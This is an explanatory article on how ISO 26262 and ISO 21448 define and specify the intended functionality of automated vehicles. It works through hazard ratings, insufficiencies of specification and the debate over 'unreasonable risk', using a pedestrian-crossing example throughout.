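# Specifying intended functionality for learning and open-context automotive systems under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

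## What do ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 each cover?

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Most safety engineering for automated driving functions is done within them. ISO 26262, titled *Functional safety*, covers systems that malfunction, such as a controller that computes the wrong brake pressure. ISO 21448, titled *Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), covers systems that endanger people even though nothing has broken.

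Both standards aim for the absence of unreasonable risk, not zero risk. ISO (2022) defines unreasonable risk as risk that people would judge unacceptable in the given context, according to "valid societal moral concepts". Schildbach (2018) points out in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that ISO 26262 is not itself a law in the United States or the European Union. It still matters indirectly in court. A German manufacturer can escape liability for a defect by proving that it could not have avoided or noticed the defect given the state of technology at delivery, and ISO 26262 more or less counts as the record of that state for functional safety.

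### The ISO 26262 process on a braking system

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) sets the order of the early work: define the item, analyse the hazards and rate their risk, then write a functional safety concept. Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) carried out all three steps for ordinary brakes in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, a public report for the US road safety regulator, NHTSA.

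The item is the system, or combination of systems, that implements a vehicle-level function and to which engineers apply ISO 26262. Here it was a hydraulic braking system with antilock brakes, traction control and electronic stability control. The analysts defined the item's boundary, listed the interactions across it, such as braking requests from adaptive cruise control, and recorded their assumptions. The item definition describes nominal behaviour and limits, but not the hardware and software, which engineers specify later.

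The next step is the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), in which the team examines how each of the item's functions could go wrong. For example, one command in the braking system increases hydraulic pressure at all four wheels. It is dangerous if this command fails to come when cruise control requests braking, because the car slows too little, or if it comes when neither the driver nor another system has requested braking, because the car slows without reason. Becker and colleagues identified nine such hazards at vehicle level and assessed them in 201 driving situations, which combined factors such as speed, traffic, pedestrian presence and road surface.

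A hazard in a particular situation is a hazardous event, and the team rates each event on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the driving situation occurs. It does not measure how often the part fails.
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control), judged for an average driver in a fit state.

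The three ratings together give an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A (least strict) to D (strictest). Schildbach's shortcut for the lookup table is to add the three numbers. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Any lower total, or a zero on any scale, means QM ("quality management"), which requires nothing beyond normal engineering practice.

Suppose a car brakes hard for no reason at motorway speed in dense traffic. A team that rates the event S3, E4 and C3 gets a sum of 10, which means ASIL D. A team that thinks most drivers could still prevent the crash would choose C2 and get ASIL C. The examples in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) are consistent with this, with some types of unwanted braking listed under D and others under C. The rating also depends on how the team drew the item's boundary. Becker and colleagues note that an unwanted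 swerve may rate lower as a brake hazard than as a steering hazard, since a brake analysis assumes that the driver still has working steering. A potentially fatal event can rate ASIL A or even QM if the situation is rare enough or the driver can easily recover.

The team sets a safety goal for every hazardous event with an ASIL. A safety goal is a top-level requirement, such as "avoid unintended deceleration". The 2018 clause, quoted in *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020), lets a team merge similar goals if the merged goal takes the highest ASIL among them. The braking study had eight goals for its nine hazards, with ratings from QM to D.

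Engineers derive functional safety requirements from the safety goals. A requirement might call for a fault detector, a redundant part, a driver warning or a switch to a safe state, and it inherits the highest ASIL of the goals it serves. Becker and colleagues derived 198 functional safety requirements. Engineers then refine these into technical requirements for hardware and software. Hardware fails at random, so the standard sets numerical targets for it. Schildbach cites 10 faults per billion hours for ASIL D and 100 for ASIL B and C. Software errors come from wrong requirements or wrong code rather than wear, so the standard relies mainly on a disciplined development process.

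This sequence is drawn as a V. Requirements become more detailed down the left side, engineers build the system at the bottom, and verification tests go up the right side, each level checking the requirements opposite it. Safety validation, at the top, checks whether the safety goals are adequate and whether the whole vehicle achieves them. Becker and colleagues outlined 11 possible test scenarios in which engineers drive a set manoeuvre, inject a simulated fault and check whether the safety goal is still met. They describe these as a small fraction of what a real programme may need.

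### Harm without a fault

Every step above starts from a malfunction, meaning a departure from what the designers intended. ISO states that the series "does not address the nominal performance" of these systems. This limit is tolerable for brakes, because engineers have long known what good brakes do, but it becomes a serious gap when a function has to interpret its surroundings.

In an example from ISO, an automatic emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The driver behind faces the same danger as in a hydraulic fault. A HARA under ISO 26262 would still list unwanted braking as a hazard, but the resulting measures are meant to detect faults, and this system has none. ISO 21448 covers such cases, in which harm comes from *functional insufficiencies*. An insufficiency is either an inadequate or incomplete specification or a technical limit,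 such as the range of a sensor. The circumstance that exposes the insufficiency is called the triggering condition, which here is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle.

ISO treats inadequate specifications separately from the faults covered by ISO 26262, even though they could be called systematic faults. It explains that the countermeasures differ because the ISO 26262 series assumes the intended functionality is safe and addresses deviations from it. The next section discusses exactly what "intended" means. ISO divides the causes of hazards among the standards roughly as follows.

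| Cause of the hazard | Where ISO places it |
|---|---|
| Faults in electrical or electronic systems | ISO 26262 |
| Functional insufficiencies, including those of AI-based algorithms | ISO 21448 |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 |
| Weather, passive infrastructure, other road users | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and several specific standards |
| Attacks on security vulnerabilities | ISO/SAE 21434 |
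| The technology itself, such as a lidar beam that damages eyes | Specific standards, such as IEC 60825 |

ISO 21448 applies to functions that need situational awareness and get it from complex sensors and algorithms. It covers emergency intervention systems, all driving automation from Level 1 to Level 5, and remote operators whose actions can affect safety. It also covers two forms of foreseeable misuse: a driver may cause dangerous behaviour directly, for example by switching on a highway function in a city, or may be unable to correct it, for example after falling asleep while supervising. The standard excludes deliberate abuse, as well as electric shock, fire and similar hazards unless the function itself directly causes them. It also excludes established systems with trusted test methods, such as stability control and airbags, so only ISO 26262 applies to much of the braking system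 described above.

### The crossing example and some basic terms

Suppose the specification of a self-driving car for use in town includes the requirement "give way to pedestrians at a crossing", which later sections also use as an example. If the brake controller resets as someone steps out and the car keeps rolling, the problem falls under ISO 26262. If the controller works but the camera software misses a person in a dark coat at dusk, the problem falls under ISO 21448. ISO 21448 also covers the case where the software detects the person but the car drives on because the engineers had considered only people already on the crossing.

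SAE International, an engineering society, defines the levels of driving automation. At Levels 1 and 2, the system helps with steering, speed or both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the system monitors the road and a user stands ready to take over. At Level 4, the system also handles emergencies itself within set conditions, and at Level 5 it does so without limits on those conditions. An automated driving system (ADS) is a system at Levels 3 to 5.

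The set conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD). For the crossing car, they might be certain streets, speeds below 50 km/h and no snow. ISO takes the phrase "designed to function" from SAE's definition and adds that "designed" here means "specified", so the ODD is also something people have written down.

Public roads are an open context because nobody can list all their relevant features, and the features change. A crossing, for example, may have worn paint, temporary signals, school patrols or people pushing bicycles. Schildbach warns that the number of requirements for an automated vehicle "explodes, and may even become infinite", and suggests restricting the vehicle to well-defined environments. An operational design domain (ODD) sets such a restriction, but the streets inside it are still an open context.

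A trained component is software whose behaviour comes from learning on data instead of from hand-written instructions. The crossing car's pedestrian detector would almost certainly be one. *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (Embedded Computing Design, 2026) is a trade-press article about ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's newer document on AI in vehicles. It points out that a trained component has no source code to audit in the usual sense, so a reviewer cannot find a line of code that defines a pedestrian. The article also attributes the difference between trained and hand-written software to determinism, which is imprecise because a network with fixed weights will usually give the same output for the same input.

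Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks whether the system and the specification are adequate for real use. Suppose the specification requires a car to stop for people on a pedestrian crossing. A track test in which the car stops for a dummy on the crossing verifies that requirement. Validation checks whether stopping only for people on the crossing is good enough in a real town, and a car that passes the track test can still fail this check.

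### When no driver supervises the function

Under both standards, a driver can serve as the last barrier at Levels 1 and 2. From Level 3 upwards much of that barrier is gone, which first affects the ratings. Schildbach expects controllability to rise to C3 in general, because the person on board may be unable to drive. *SaSeVAL* (2021) works through a case in which a function that should warn of road works and hand control back to the driver gives no warning and keeps driving. The case is rated S3 for the road workers, E3, and C3 because the driver is not supposed to be watching the road, for a total of 9 and ASIL C. With an attentive driver who could easily brake (C1), the same event would total 7 and rate ASIL A. C3 does not raise every event to ASIL D, since rare or minor events still rate low, but a human driver's ability to intervene no longer lowers the rating.

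Schildbach describes a tacit assumption in ISO 26262 that a function which detects a fault can shut down and leave the vehicle in a safe state. This works with hydraulic brakes because the driver can still press the pedal, which acts on the wheels mechanically. A car with nobody at the pedal has to keep operating through the fault, at least for long enough to stop somewhere sensible. ISO 21448 has a related concept, the minimal risk condition, which is a state the vehicle enters to reduce risk when it cannot complete its trip.

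The change may be larger still for functional insufficiencies. In one of ISO's examples, a Level 2 highway assistant steers wrongly because of a weakness in its sensing. Harm follows only if the driver is also inattentive and the driver-monitoring camera fails to detect this. Without a supervising driver, the sensing weakness is enough to cause harm, unless the designers have replaced the driver with another safeguard.

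### Editions and revisions

ISO published ISO 26262 in November 2011, adapting the cross-industry standard IEC 61508 for passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The second edition, published in December 2018, added trucks, buses and motorcycles. ISO first published its standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) in January 2019 as a preliminary document, the publicly available specification ISO/PAS 21448. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) was aimed mainly at driving automation Levels 1 and 2, with a caution that higher levels might need additional measures. The full standard, ISO 21448, replaced it in June 2022. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers all levels and adds a clause on what manufacturers do once customers are using the function.

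ISO is now revising both standards. The second edition of ISO 21448 is a working draft, an early stage, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, whose latest entry dates from 3 July 2026. The parts of ISO 26262 are at different stages. Part 1 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, the vocabulary, was a working draft when its comment period closed on 3 March 2026. Part 3, the source of the process described above, is also listed as a working draft, and DIN's *Road vehicles*, the project entry at the German standards institute, gives it a new title, "Product development at the item level". Part 6, on software, appears to have reached a later stage by mid-2026, that of a draft international standard on which national bodies vote. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the certification company UL predicted that the third edition would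 appear sometime in 2027. That date looks optimistic, since the vocabulary was still a working draft this spring. Until the new editions appear, the definitions of 2018 and 2022 apply.

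## What does "intended" mean in the two standards?

In ISO 21448, "intended" has a narrower meaning than "what people want". ISO (2022) defines intended functionality as "specified functionality" at the level of the whole vehicle. Intended behaviour is the behaviour of that functionality, which ISO explains as whatever the developer considers nominal, given the limits of the components and technology. Suppose the crossing car's specification requires it to stop for people on the crossing and covers nobody else. Driving past someone who is waiting at the kerb is then intended behaviour, even if everyone on the project would have wanted the car to stop.

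In *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019) take "intended" in both ISO 26262 and the 2019 version of ISO 21448 to mean explicitly expressed. They use "aimed" for what people actually meant. The next section covers this difference.

### The definitions in 2019 and 2022

ISO reworked its definitions between the preliminary document of 2019 and the full standard of 2022, in particular to clarify how hazards arise.

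| Term in 2022 | ISO/PAS 21448 (2019) | ISO 21448 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended functionality | "behaviour specified for a system" | "specified functionality", at vehicle level |
| Intended behaviour | "specified behaviour of the intended functionality", including interaction with items | "behaviour of the intended functionality" |
| Functional insufficiency | Appears in the text without a definition | An insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency |
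| Insufficiency of specification | No entry | A specification, "possibly incomplete", that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it |
| Performance insufficiency | "Performance limitation": an insufficiency in the implementation of the intended functionality | A limit of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it |
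| Triggering condition | "Triggering event": conditions of a driving scenario that start a system reaction "possibly leading to a hazardous event" | A condition of a scenario that starts a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour |

The 2022 definitions of both insufficiencies also cover a system's inability to prevent, or detect and mitigate, foreseeable indirect misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while supervising.

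The main addition in the 2022 edition is the entry for "insufficiency of specification", which makes the specification itself a possible cause of harm. The nearest terms defined in 2019 were "performance limitation", which placed the problem in the implementation, and "unexpected item behaviour", which meant unintended behaviour that nobody had specified. The 2022 edition dropped the second term. ISO gives two examples of insufficient specification. In one, an incomplete requirement for following distance lets an adaptive cruise control drive too close to the car in front. In the other, a car cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it.

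ISO also uses "specification" broadly. The word covers requirements that engineers derive later from safety analyses or assumptions about other systems, even if their company keeps those requirements in a database and doesn't call them the specification.

A gap is an insufficiency only if it can contribute to danger, and ISO calls it a *potential* insufficiency until analysts have established that it can. A specification may therefore be incomplete in many harmless ways without being insufficient in the standard's sense. An insufficiency may exist before anyone knows about it.

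The meaning of validation also changed. In the 2019 document, ISO defined it as gaining confidence that an item can accomplish "its expected functionalities and missions". The 2022 edition has no separate entry for validation, but a note describes it as assurance, from examination and tests, that the function will meet its acceptance criteria, which are criteria for tolerable risk. The newer wording omits "expected", and a developer who follows it checks the function against a level of risk.

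### How a specification can be insufficient

These definitions seem to make it hard to explain how a specification could be wrong. If the specification defines what is intended, a car that follows it exactly does everything it was intended to do.

In the standard, the specification defines what behaviour is intended, but whether that behaviour is acceptable depends on whether its risk is unreasonable. That judgement rests on societal moral concepts, which lie outside the developer's documents. In the crossing example, a car that ignores people at the kerb complies with the specification. The specification is still insufficient if a car built exactly to it exposes pedestrians to a risk that society would not accept.

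This answer leaves out a kind of failure that matters to customers. Suppose the engineers add a requirement to stop whenever anyone stands within five metres of a crossing. If there is a bus stop next to the crossing, the car might wait for several minutes for people who are only waiting for their bus. Nobody wanted this behaviour, but ISO 21448 does not address it as long as it creates no unreasonable risk. ISO acknowledges this in a note saying that intended behaviour "might not match the driver's expectation" even though it poses no unreasonable risk.

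Expectations do matter when a mismatch is dangerous. ISO lists "divergent human expectations" among the causes of hazardous behaviour, and one of its examples is a driver who believes a function is on when it is off. If the crossing car stops for people at a bus stop and the driver behind runs into it because they did not expect it to stop, the unwanted stop becomes a safety problem that the standard covers.

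The specification can also include people's wishes. According to ISO, a use case description can include the "desired behaviour", and a scenario can include goals and values. ISO's example of a value is putting pedestrians' safety ahead of avoiding monetary damage. Such a preference becomes part of what is intended only once a developer has written it down.

### Design intent in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 also defines malfunctions relative to what a system's designers intended. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) quotes the 2018 edition's definition of malfunctioning behaviour as "failure or unintended behavior of an item with respect to its design intent". A malfunction is therefore either a failure, such as a broken sensor, or behaviour that goes against the design. FAME's *Malfunctioning behaviour* (2024), an entry in a European taxonomy for automated mobility,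 uses almost the same words for automated driving systems.

"Design intent" is a looser phrase than "specified functionality". If the engineers meant the car to stop for people at the kerb but forgot to write this down, a car that doesn't stop departs from their intent but matches their document. On a broad reading of "design intent", this would be a malfunction. The definition of intended functionality that Poddey and colleagues quote from ISO 26262 supports a narrower reading, limited to what was specified, because it refers to "behavior specified for an item, system, or element excluding safety mechanisms". The narrower reading is also easier to apply, since testers can't compare a car with an intention nobody recorded.

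On either reading, engineers who apply ISO 26262 assume that the intent itself is safe, an assumption that Koopman and Widen describe as implicit. Engineers make this assumption partly because they take the item definition as given when they start the hazard analysis. A team that analyses the function "stop for people on the crossing" will consider a car that fails to stop, stops too late or stops without reason. The procedure does not prompt the team to ask whether the function should also cover people at the kerb.

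The sentence quoted in the previous section, which excludes nominal performance from ISO 26262, comes from the 2011 edition. ISO's marked-up comparison of the two editions of the vocabulary shows that the 2018 revision deleted it. This did not widen the scope, because the 2018 text still addresses only hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour.

### Four causes of one crossing collision

In each of the following cases, the crossing car fails to brake in time and hits a pedestrian. The collisions might look much the same to a witness, but the standards classify the cases differently.

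| What went wrong | Classification | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The camera freezes and keeps sending an old image of an empty crossing. | Malfunctioning behaviour (ISO 26262) | Fault detection, a second sensor, a safe stop |
| The camera works as designed, but the system does not detect a person in a dark coat at dusk. | Performance insufficiency; the coat and the poor light are the triggering condition (ISO 21448) | Better sensing, lower speed at dusk |
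| The system detects a person at the kerb but may brake only for people already on the crossing, so it brakes too late. | Insufficiency of specification; the person stepping out is the triggering condition (ISO 21448) | A requirement that covers people about to cross |
| The user starts the trip in snow, outside the operational design domain (ODD), and the car does not recognise the snow-covered crossing. | Reasonably foreseeable direct misuse (mainly ISO 21448) | Blocking activation in snow, better information for users |

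The classification matters because each cause needs a different fix. A second camera of the same type would help if the first one froze, but it would do little about the dark coat and nothing about the missing requirement.

The boundaries are less clear in practice than the table suggests, because whether a case is a missed detection or a missing requirement depends partly on what someone wrote down. ISO gives two examples in which a car misunderstands a road sign. It calls the problem a performance insufficiency when an emergency braking system mistakes a sign for a vehicle, and an insufficiency of specification when a car cannot process an uncommon sign because the specification omits it. The dark coat could also fit either category. It reveals a performance insufficiency if the detector's requirements include dusk and the detector cannot meet them, but an insufficiency of specification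 if the requirements mention only daylight, since ISO 21448 covers inadequate specifications for individual electronic components as well as for the whole vehicle.

Faults and insufficiencies also overlap. Suppose the vehicle-level specification requires the car to stop for people at the kerb, but an engineer omits this from the software requirements. The car then deviates from its intended functionality, which suggests a systematic fault under ISO 26262. The software requirements are also an incomplete specification of a component, which suggests an insufficiency under ISO 21448. ISO allows teams to draw on both standards when they gather requirements. In a case like this, covering the omission in at least one analysis is more important than settling which standard applies.

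Misuse usually combines with a weakness in the car. ISO treats direct misuse as a possible triggering condition, so the collision in the snow needs both a user who starts the trip and a car that cannot cope with snow. Starting the trip is direct misuse whether or not the car has a component meant to prevent activation outside the ODD. What counts as misuse also depends on the manufacturer's intention, because ISO defines misuse as usage "not intended by the manufacturer or the service provider". The same trip would be normal use if the manufacturer had included snow in the ODD.

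A weakness may also be harmless on its own. ISO 21448 calls an insufficiency "multiple-point" if it leads to hazardous behaviour only together with insufficiencies in other elements. If the crossing car also has a lidar, a laser sensor that works in the dark, the camera can miss the person in the dark coat without causing a collision as long as the lidar detects them. If the lidar is broken that evening and the car hits the person, the collision results from both the lidar fault, which falls under ISO 26262, and the camera's insufficiency, which falls under ISO 21448.

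### The specification clause and how developers revise it

In Clause 5 of ISO 21448, "Specification and design", developers specify the intended functionality and consider the system's design and architecture, its performance insufficiencies, and countermeasures. Insufficiencies have had their own heading only since 2022. The clause takes up about four of the document's nearly 180 pages, according to the contents list in ISO's preview.

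In the 2019 document, the specification includes the relevant use cases, each made up of several scenarios. In the 2022 edition, a use case can record the desired behaviour, the system boundaries, the function's limits, such as its maximum speed and braking, and assumptions about people and surroundings. For the crossing car, one use case might be "pass a marked crossing in town at up to 50 km/h, giving way to pedestrians", perhaps assuming that adults look before they step out. ISO notes that a use case typically describes its scenarios in abstract terms and does not list them all.

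Developers are not expected to get the specification right at the first attempt. The later clauses lead them back to it, and for the crossing car the process could go as follows:

1. Under Clause 6, the team identifies the hazard of hitting a pedestrian, evaluates the risk and sets a criterion for the risk that may remain.
2. Under Clause 7, the team looks for potential insufficiencies and triggering conditions. It finds that a person may step off the kerb too late for the car to stop, and judges the car's response unacceptable.
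3. Under Clause 8, the team chooses a remedy. It can change the system, restrict the function, hand authority back to a person or deal with misuse. Here it could extend the requirement to people at the kerb, or remove streets with busy crossings from the ODD.
4. Clause 8.4 has the team update the input to "Specification and design", and the analysis starts again from the revised version.

Clauses 9 to 12 cover testing in known and unknown scenarios and the recommendation for release, and Clause 13 covers problems that appear once customers use the function. ISO calls the change made under Clause 8 a *functional modification*, which it defines as "alteration of a functional specification".

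Since "intended" means "specified", each revision of the specification changes what is intended, so the same behaviour may be classified differently. Under the first version, driving past a person at the kerb was intended behaviour, but the specification was insufficient. After the team adds people at the kerb to the specification, a software defect that makes the car drive past them is a malfunction under ISO 26262. If the team instead removes the street from the ODD, a user who activates the system there is misusing it.

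The process depends on the team recognising what its specification leaves out. Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024) observe in *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* that ISO 21448 does not define how developers should specify behaviour. The standard does provide a place for such requirements, the *vehicle-level SOTIF strategy*, which is a set of vehicle-level requirements that supports design, verification and validation. Salem and colleagues add that the standard at least implicitly requires developers to find insufficiencies in the specified behaviour, but does not explain how.

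Their main example is also a pedestrian crossing. Stopping for a pedestrian on the marked area seems an obvious requirement, but developers must also decide what the car should do when someone crosses just outside the markings. They might reasonably expect an adult to wait for the car, but a child might walk out believing that the crossing gives them right of way. Passengers may want the car to stop only when a collision is imminent, while pedestrians may want it to slow down early. Each decision relies on assumptions about people, and a reviewer can check those assumptions only if the developers have recorded them.

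ISO 21448 leaves the format of a specification open, which is understandable because it would be hard to prescribe one format for both an emergency brake and a driverless taxi. As a result, two companies can follow the same clauses with specifications of very different quality. In 2019, ISO explicitly made only the objectives of each clause binding, and a developer could claim compliance by listing the objectives and arguing that it had achieved them. A later section covers methods for specifying behaviour more precisely, including the one that Salem and colleagues propose.

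### Is "absence of unreasonable risk" too narrow?

If a specification is tested for unreasonable risk, the definition of risk determines which flaws the test can reveal. Both standards define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and in ISO 26262 harm means physical harm to people. Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a legal scholar, argue that this definition is too narrow for vehicles without drivers. Besides avoiding crashes, a human driver handles surprises, keeps the car out of conditions it cannot manage, cooperates with other road users and obeys the law. Without a driver, the vehicle must do these tasks.

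One of their examples comes from San Francisco, where emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work. The fire department's count later rose to 74. Nobody definitively showed that any of these cases injured anyone, but the robotaxis delayed crews and took up their attention. A robotaxi that stops in its lane because it cannot handle a situation may reduce its own risk of a crash while blocking a fire engine.

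Their other examples concern fairness and law. If automated vehicles halved total road deaths but doubled pedestrian deaths, many people would reject the result. Koopman and Widen expect that people would also object to a company that programmed its cars to break the law by rolling slowly through stop signs, even if a study found that cars that do this have fewer rear-end collisions.

They also question how ISO 21448 deals with an open context. They read it as assuming that developers can write a complete enough specification before release to avoid unreasonable risk. That assumption may fail if much of the danger comes from a very large number of extremely rare hazards. The standard allows for improvement after release, but it still expects the risk to be acceptable at release.

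Koopman and Widen therefore propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints. Absence of unreasonable risk would be one constraint, and others could limit harm to particular groups or require the vehicle to obey traffic law. Their definition of risk covers patterns of losses and the importance of the consequences to stakeholders. "Loss" would include damage to property and the environment, and wider harm to society. They present these definitions as the start of a discussion.

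In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) reply that the existing concept of risk is flexible enough. Engineers could still define risk by the probability and severity of harm, but broaden "harm" to include violations of things people value, such as mobility or legality. They think the new term "loss" mostly moves the difficulty from one word to another.

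They also see a practical advantage in the term *unreasonable* risk, because it makes clear that some risk will remain. In everyday use, "safe" often means free from any danger. A law written with that meaning could leave developers unsure of their legal position or even keep automated vehicles off the road, since a car can approach zero risk only by giving up much of its usefulness. UN Regulation No. 157 and the EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which govern the approval of automated vehicles, both require systems to be free of unreasonable risk. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) also bases its model of a safety argument on this concept, because careful development can reduce the risk of driving on public roads but never eliminate it. That paper and the one by Nolte and colleagues come largely from the same institute in Braunschweig, so they are not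 independent support for the idea.

Koopman and Widen have the stronger case on the current wording. Nolte and colleagues' solution works only if "harm" covers more than physical harm to people, and ISO 26262 does not define it that way. Developers could interpret the term broadly, but Koopman and Widen point out that a company mainly interested in compliance has a reason to choose the reading that is cheapest to meet. The blocked fire engine fits the existing definition only if analysts trace the delay to a possible injury. The rolling stop fits less well, because in the hypothetical case it reduces injuries. These problems don't require abandoning "unreasonable risk", which Koopman and Widen would keep as one constraint among several.

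Neither proposal would ensure that a specification covers everything people want. The car that waits beside the bus stop would still count as safe unless someone had listed mobility among the constraints or protected values, and that list would be another document someone has to write.

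## Why do stated expectations leave room for interpretation?

People who agree on what they want from a vehicle still cannot write all of it down. Poddey and colleagues at Bosch explain this through three things that every developer has to describe: the purpose of the system, such as driving itself on a motorway; the context, such as German motorways in daytime; and the realisation, meaning the technical system that developers build. Developers need all three descriptions at every level of the design, down to a single component.

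### Purpose, context and realisation depend on one another

Nobody can completely describe an automotive system's context, purpose or realisation. A public road is an open context. The purpose depends partly on expectations that people hold but do not state. The realisation can surprise even its builders, because a complex system's behaviour emerges from how its parts interact.

Developers also cannot finish the descriptions one at a time, because each depends on the others. Which features of a road matter depends on the car's sensors. Metal structures matter to a car with radar, but heat radiation matters only if the car has a sensor that responds to it. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives a similar example from industry. If an infrared camera detects workers, their clothing is part of the relevant context, since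 the camera works only if body heat shows through the clothing. The purpose depends on the context and the car as well, because what people can sensibly demand of a car at a crossing depends on how far its sensors reach and how hard it can brake.

According to Poddey and colleagues, the *aimed* purpose (what people want) and the *intended* purpose (what they have expressed) differ even when everyone has been careful. A developer, a customer or the public may well be able to say what a particular car should do in a particular situation. But they cannot list every case that matters, so they state their expectations in abstract terms. Someone then has to interpret those terms in each case, and the same words may require different behaviour in different cases.

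### One rule in six settings

The rule "give way to pedestrians at a crossing" illustrates Poddey and colleagues' point, though the example is not theirs. In each setting below, the car is approaching a marked crossing in town.

If a woman stands at the kerb and looks at the car, nearly everyone would want it to stop, so the phrase "at a crossing" has to include the kerb.

Suppose a pedestrian who has priority waves the car on. The rule still applies word for word, but if the car stops and waits, neither of them gets anywhere. The rule is meant to let her go first, and she has declined. A human driver would drive on. Whether the car should do the same depends on how it is implemented. If it cannot tell this wave from someone hailing a taxi, it should wait a few seconds, and a requirement to drive on that is sensible for a more capable car could be reckless for this one.

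In another setting, four pedestrians are chatting on the kerb at a crossing, with their backs to the road. None of them wants to cross, but the car cannot infer this from their position alone, so the developers need some account of intention, which no sensor measures directly. A driver would slow down, watch for someone turning round, and pass. The developers could write "pass slowly if nobody is about to cross", but then they would have to define "about to".

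Suppose a stopped bus hides a child who is about to step onto the crossing. The car detects nobody, so on a literal reading the rule requires nothing. A careful driver would still slow down, by an amount that depends on the view and the brakes. If the child would come into view 8 metres ahead, and the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², it needs 0.5*v* + *v*²/16 metres to stop from a speed of *v* metres per second. It can therefore stop within 8 metres only if *v* is at most 8, or about 29 km/h. From 50 km/h it would need 19 metres. The rule therefore implies an unwritten speed limit, which changes with the parked vehicles and the car's hardware.

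The rule can also conflict with an authority it does not cover. Suppose a police officer holds back pedestrians and beckons the car forward. The car should go, although people are waiting to cross. If the detector classes the officer as a pedestrian on the crossing, the car will give way to the officer instead of following the signal to move.

Finally, suppose a man steps off the kerb 10 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. With the same brakes, the car would hit him at about 43 km/h. The car can no longer give way, and the rule does not rank the remaining options, such as braking in lane or swerving towards oncoming traffic. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) points out that a Level 4 system has no backup driver for such moments. Its specification has to settle what the car does even when it cannot reach a completely safe state.

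Adding conditions to a rule improves it but still leaves room for interpretation. A more detailed rule might require a car to give way to pedestrians who want to cross, unless they decline or an officer directs otherwise, and to approach slowly where something blocks the view. The words "want", "decline" and "slowly" still need interpreting. Different circumstances can also occur together. For example, a pedestrian who waves the car on may have a child beside her who has not noticed the car. Twenty yes-or-no features of a scene give more than a million combinations, and the list of possible features on a public road is endless.

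*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty for autonomous systems in general: what is obviously reasonable to a person in a given situation is very hard to turn into requirements. One example, much like the crossing rule, is to stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian. Engineers have to translate this rule into separate requirements for perceiving the pedestrian, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. Each part has its own vocabulary, and checking one part is much easier than checking that the parts together produce the behaviour people wanted.

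### How gaps arise on the way to a specification

Developers turn a wish into a working system in many steps, which include putting the wish into words, turning the words into requirements, splitting the requirements among components and writing code. Poddey and colleagues call each step a deduction, a term they also use for generalising from observations. Every deduction produces a simpler picture of the world and rests on assumptions that the developers may not have noticed. If an assumption is false, the result no longer corresponds to what the developers started from, and this mismatch is called the *deductive gap*.

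The idea goes back to *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, a paper that Spanfelner, Richter and other engineers at Bosch and the testing company TÜV SÜD published soon after the first edition of ISO 26262. Wolfgang Branz of Bosch worked on both analyses, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The safety goal in the paper's example is to prevent unintended activation of the emergency brake. Nobody can test this until someone has defined "unintended". The engineers might write that the brake must not activate if the system detects no obstacle, so activation counts as unintended only in that case. Elsewhere in the paper, a radar that cannot measure height mistakes a drinks can or a gully cover for a car. A car that brakes for the can meets the new requirement, because it detected an "obstacle", but it still endangers the driver behind. The original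 goal was itself deduced from the wish that nobody gets hurt, and it also rules out some braking that would hurt nobody.

Poddey and colleagues name two particular gaps:

- A *semantic gap* is a deductive gap that arises in working from language, for example when an engineer takes "at a crossing" to exclude the kerb.
- The *specification gap* is the difference between what a concrete specification produces in the world and what people aimed at. It accumulates over several deductions, starting with the first attempt to put the purpose into words.

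Such gaps cause every car built to the same specification to mishandle the same setting, whereas a random hardware fault, such as a broken sensor, affects one car.

### Notation for the modelled, effective and valid system

Poddey and colleagues use *T* for purpose, context and realisation together, and add marks to distinguish what developers believe from what is true. The crossing examples in the table are illustrations.

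| Symbol | Meaning | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| T̄ (modelled) | What the developers expect, in their heads, documents and code | People who want to cross face the road, and the car detects them at 40 metres |
| T† (effective) | What actually holds when the system operates | Some people step out while looking at a phone, and in heavy rain the car detects them at 25 metres |
| T̃ (perfectly valid) | Solutions that carry no risk at all | A car that responds as it should in every setting |
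| T̃ + loss (valid) | The perfect solutions plus those whose possible losses stay below an unacceptable level | A car that sometimes waits for people who are only chatting |

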